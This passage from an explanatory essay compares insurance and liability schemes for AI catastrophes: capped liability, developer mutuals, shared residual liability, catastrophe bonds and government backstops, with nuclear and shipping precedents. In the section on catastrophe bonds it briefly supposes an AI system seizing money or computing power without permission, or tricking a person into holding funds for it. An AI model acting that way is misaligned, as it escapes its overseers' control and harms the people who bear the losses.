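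The neighbors could vote for members of Congress, who have renewed the Act several times. The latest renewal, passed in 2024, runs until the end of 2065. Many of the people who will live near a reactor by then were too young to vote in 2024 or had not been born.

### Capping what AI developers owe

Trout (2024), then an independent researcher, proposed a similar bargain for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

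Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. In the water-plant case, the townspeople could not sue the plant's operator, even if it had ignored warnings about its security. This would make insurance easier to sell, because insurers would face fewer lawsuits and would know which company owed the damages. But victims could receive less money. If the developer could pay $5 billion and the operator another $3 billion, the townspeople would lose the operator's $3 billion, unless the law let the developer recover it from the operator and pass it on to them.

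Trout argues that a cap on liability need not make companies careless, because every company already has one in effect: it cannot pay more than it owns. If lawmakers set the legal cap well above that amount and require insurance, the company has more at stake than before. Without a cap, premiums might be so high that nobody could afford them. Trout also suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to develop less AI without making them more careful. He counts the reduced development as a loss because other people benefit from the technology.

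The reply works for a developer with relatively little money. If it has $5 billion and buys the $20 billion of cover that Trout thinks a company could obtain, its victims can collect $25 billion, so a $200 billion cap makes no difference. But a developer with $400 billion of its own could have paid for the whole disaster. The cap would let it keep half of that at its victims' expense, so the richest companies would receive the largest subsidy.

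Trout's point about doing less can also support arguments both for and against a higher cap. A company can reduce the risk to people by training fewer dangerous models, as well as by testing them more carefully. Customers might regret the lost products, but someone who never expected to benefit much from them could reasonably prefer a higher cap.

### Having developers insure one another

The nuclear industry's second layer of coverage, in which reactor operators share losses, raises far more than its insurers could. Several writers want AI developers to share losses in a similar way, but there are so few developers that each would have to promise much more. To match the $15 billion that 95 reactors can raise at $158 million each, five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each.

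One way to organize this is a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that such an insurer would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared safety research. Each member would have its own money at risk if another was careless.

Dattani and Kvist founded Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they share its financial interest in compulsory insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the company also develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers. Trout and colleagues, who also recommend a mutual, include staff from that company, the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

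The best evidence for a mutual comes from nuclear power. Power companies own a mutual that insures their plants, and its members must also belong to an industry safety institute that inspects them. When one company did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the government regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs, according to Trout's 2024 account. An outside insurer might have had trouble getting the same result.

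British shipowners founded the first of their mutual clubs in 1855, when insurers did not want to cover injuries to crews and damage to other people's property. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026). The clubs share any claim above $10 million and buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. Members would have to contribute more toward a larger claim, up to about $9 billion in total.

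Afroze proposes similar pools for companies that make or use AI in finance, health care and hiring. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving that anyone was careless, which would spare them years of litigation. The pool would then recover the money from any member that had broken its rules. Each pool would pay up to $50 million of a claim, and the pools would together pay the rest up to $500 million, with reinsurance above that.

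These sums are closer to the losses from a faulty medical system than to those from a national catastrophe. Even the $9 billion that the world's shipowners can raise, after 170 years of practice, would pay for only about 2 percent of a $400 billion loss. A mutual may still reduce the danger, but its members could also agree on weak standards. An AI mutual would be independent of any single developer but not of developers as a group, and they all want to release new models quickly.

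*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes exposing developers to much larger losses. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, its competitors would have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue.

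Suppose the developer with $5 billion causes the $400 billion disaster, and its four competitors have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. They would owe $158 billion, $118.5 billion, $79 billion and $39.5 billion of the remaining $395 billion, which would give them a strong interest in the developer's safety. In the earlier example, the developer had a 1 percent chance of disaster each year and would not spend $500 million to halve it. If it did, its competitors would together save almost $2 billion a year in expected payments. The one with the largest share would save $790 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the precautions alone.

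The companies would need to cooperate to make use of this incentive. They could agree on safety practices and share tools, and Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law. But they cannot judge the risk from another developer well without inspecting its most valuable secrets, which it may not want competitors to see.

A developer might also take less care if it expected others to pay. Friedman answers that competitors would owe nothing until the responsible company had spent everything it had. He then concedes that the law might sometimes keep that company in business, for instance if it was close to a major advance in safety. This exception would be hard to apply, because almost any developer could claim to be close to such an advance. His better reply is that victims already pay when a company runs out of money.

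The more serious danger is that one company's failure would cause the others to fail. If the competitor with the smallest share had only $20 billion, it would go bankrupt and leave $19.5 billion unpaid. A catastrophe would probably also frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry just as the companies had to pay. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, including those of companies uninvolved in the accident. If AI developers lost business in a similar way, they might be able to pay only a small part of what they owed.

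Shared liability could also seem unfair to a careful developer that had to pay for a reckless one. But if either the careful developer or the woman who fell ill after the attack on her town's water plant must bear the loss, there is a good case for choosing the developer, because it has profited from the industry and she has not.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds avoid the danger that the companies that owe the money will fail together. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, which would sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets, ready to pay claims if the disaster named in the bonds happened.

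Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, whose proposal appeared in AI Frontiers, estimate how large the market might be. They assume investors would face an expected loss of 2 percent of their money each year. Because nobody knows the real odds, investors would want another four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the bond's value a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, that $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from such a market.

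Even $5 billion would cover only 1.25 percent of a $400 billion loss. To cover all of it, developers would have to pay investors $40 billion to $56 billion a year. They would also need to raise several times the amount investors now have in all catastrophe bonds, most of which cover natural disasters. Trout and colleagues point out that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance, partly because investors must put up the full amount in advance.

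The contract must also define when the bonds pay. Payment could wait until a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. The contract could instead name a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of money or computing power without permission. Victims would get help sooner, but the bonds might pay when no catastrophe had happened or fail to pay when one had. One reader of the proposal asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into holding the money for it.

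A third option is for bonds to pay out when AI causes industry-wide losses above a set amount. Lawyers would not have to prove which company was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil would offset this by using an independent safety index to set what developers pay investors, with safer developers paying less. They suggest that early bonds might combine methods, for example by setting money aside as soon as a measurable event occurs and releasing it after a court ruling.

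Reti and Weil argue that investors' refusal to buy the bonds at a plausible price would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because, like insurers, they could not price the risk, or because they did not want to lose money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell.

### The government as insurer of last resort

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Banks had required borrowers to have terrorism cover, so major construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI catastrophe would have similar effects. They estimate that a catastrophe causing $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew. A government that had already agreed to pay the largest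 losses could prevent some of this.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a three-tier scheme. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. Under the nuclear scheme, by contrast, reactor owners must pay $15 billion toward a large accident before Congress considers helping. Stetler's industry pool is for smaller losses, so in a catastrophe the public might have to pay as soon as the private policies ran out.

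If the private policies paid $2 billion of the $400 billion loss and the government paid the rest, the public would pay about $3,000 for each American household. Tran (2026) warns in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that state-backed compensation could leave AI companies with the profits while everyone else bears the losses. Governments often accept this arrangement for vaccines, which also protect people who don't take them. It is less clear that they should accept it for commercial AI products.

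The government may be unable to avoid the cost in any case. Officials usually pay after a disaster, and few people will believe them if they announce beforehand that they will never rescue an industry or help its victims. Trout and colleagues argue that a formal promise would at least let the government demand premiums and better security in return. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a small profit. The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance, and there is evidence that it has made people less careful. Congress has also capped that program at $100 billion a year, a quarter of the loss in the example.

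Leung and colleagues think a government backstop could cover larger losses than any other arrangement but is the least likely to be enacted, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Congress created the terrorism program only after an attack. It did pass the Price-Anderson Act before any serious accident at a commercial plant, but power companies were refusing to build without it, while AI developers are going ahead without a similar law.

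*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them according to the danger. Each company would pay a fee before training a large model. If the model carried a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $100 million. Under Weil's punitive damages, the developer in the drug-trial example paid for the same risk only if a smaller accident occurred, and then it owed $10 billion. Trout's fee would be due even if no smaller accident came first, and the developer could plan for it.

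An agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns log(x/y), where x is the share of experts who gave it and y is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. If 30 percent of the experts say that the risk is above 1 percent, that answer scores about 0.41 if the average prediction was 20 percent and about −0.29 if it was 40 percent.

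The method relies on people's tendency to expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be. An expert who believes that most of the others are honest should therefore expect to earn the most by being honest too. A developer has a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. The government would also fine companies that coordinated their answers.

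But honest experts can all be wrong in the same direction, as underwriters can when they price hypothetical disasters. If the experts were, every developer would pay the wrong fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

He would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which favors projects that many developers want. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $100 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $25 million each, the project receives (4 × √25)², or $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. This would help offset each developer's reluctance to pay for research that also benefits its rivals.

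Spending the fees on research would leave the government to pay victims from taxes or borrowing, so the fee would work more like a tax on danger than like insurance. Soares wanted AI companies to pay the people they put at risk, while Trout would return the money to the industry as research funding. Research may be the better use, because a $100 million fee divided among eight billion people is about one cent each, and good research could make all of them safer.

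The government can also pay only so much. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about three years of federal revenue. A government could borrow to cover part of such a loss, though lenders in other countries might be dealing with the same disaster. In a footnote, Trout concedes that after an existential disaster "governments are also judgment-proof". The fee could still discourage developers from running the risk. But if officials valued each life at $10 million, the fee for a 0.01 percent chance of extinction would be $8 trillion per training run, which would amount to a ban.

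### Victims in other countries

An American developer's model could cause most of its damage outside the United States. A victim in Malawi would have to find out which country's courts could hear her case and which country's law applied, and she might then have to pay for a lawsuit abroad. Tran adds that countries differ greatly in how much compensation their laws allow and how well their courts and insurers work, so two people with the same injury could receive very different sums.

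American lawmakers could open a compensation scheme to foreigners, but that would be hard to defend to taxpayers. If half of the $400 billion loss fell abroad, a full government guarantee would send $200 billion to people in other countries. If lawmakers excluded foreigners, Americans would receive a share of the industry's profits and guaranteed compensation for its disasters, while people abroad would face the same danger with neither.

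Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, the United States and other member countries contribute money after a serious nuclear accident in any of them. For an accident in the United States, the convention would currently provide up to about $57 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That would cover less than 0.02 percent of a $400 billion loss.

The compensation program for COVID-19 vaccines is a more encouraging example. International organizations set up a fund for people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects, including people living in war zones, and claimants did not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund could help the victim in Malawi if developers paid into it in advance. But she would have been harmed without agreeing to anything, whereas most people in the vaccine program had agreed to the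 injection.

### How much victims would get, and who would decide

To compare the AI proposals, suppose again that a developer with $5 billion causes $400 billion of damage. The remaining $395 billion would have to come from someone else.

| Proposal | What might be available beyond the developer's $5 billion | Who would set the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Up to about $20 billion | Lawmakers set the cap, and insurers set the safety conditions |
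| Private insurance with federal reinsurance | Possibly all of it, if Congress sets no limit | Lawmakers and insurers |
| A mutual owned by developers | $15 billion, if five members promise $3 billion each | The member companies |
| Shared residual liability | All of it, if the other developers can pay | Lawmakers choose the formula, and developers make safety agreements |
| Catastrophe bonds | Up to $0.5 billion at first, perhaps $5 billion later | Developers and investors |
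| A government insurer that charges risk fees | Possibly all of it, from taxes and borrowing | Officials choose the disasters, and experts estimate the odds |

Only other developers or the government could provide anything close to the full amount, and the developers might fail just when victims needed them. The government is more dependable, but much of its money would come from the people it was compensating.

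Voters would have the most influence over the schemes that use public money, because a legislature would have to approve them. They could demand a higher cap or stricter safety conditions, or refuse to guarantee the industry's losses at all. But refusing would not stop the development of AI, though it might have stopped Duke Power's reactors. Foreigners would have no vote, even if most of the victims lived abroad.

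The private schemes offer exposed people less. Investors in catastrophe bonds would insist on seeing a developer's safety record. Publishing that record would help the public understand the danger, but not avoid it. Afroze observes that the people AI harms often cannot protect their own interests, yet proposes pools whose boards would be elected by companies that make or use AI. Lawmakers could require pools and mutuals to reserve seats for representatives of the public, who could at least object to weak standards before an accident.

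People who live near a proposed reactor already have a stronger right than that. They can ask for a hearing before the government licenses it, and regulators must consider their objections, but they have no veto. The Carolina Environmental Study Group opposed the construction permit for one of Duke Power's plants before it challenged the cap. It lost, and both plants are still running. Nobody has a comparable right to be heard before a developer trains a new model.
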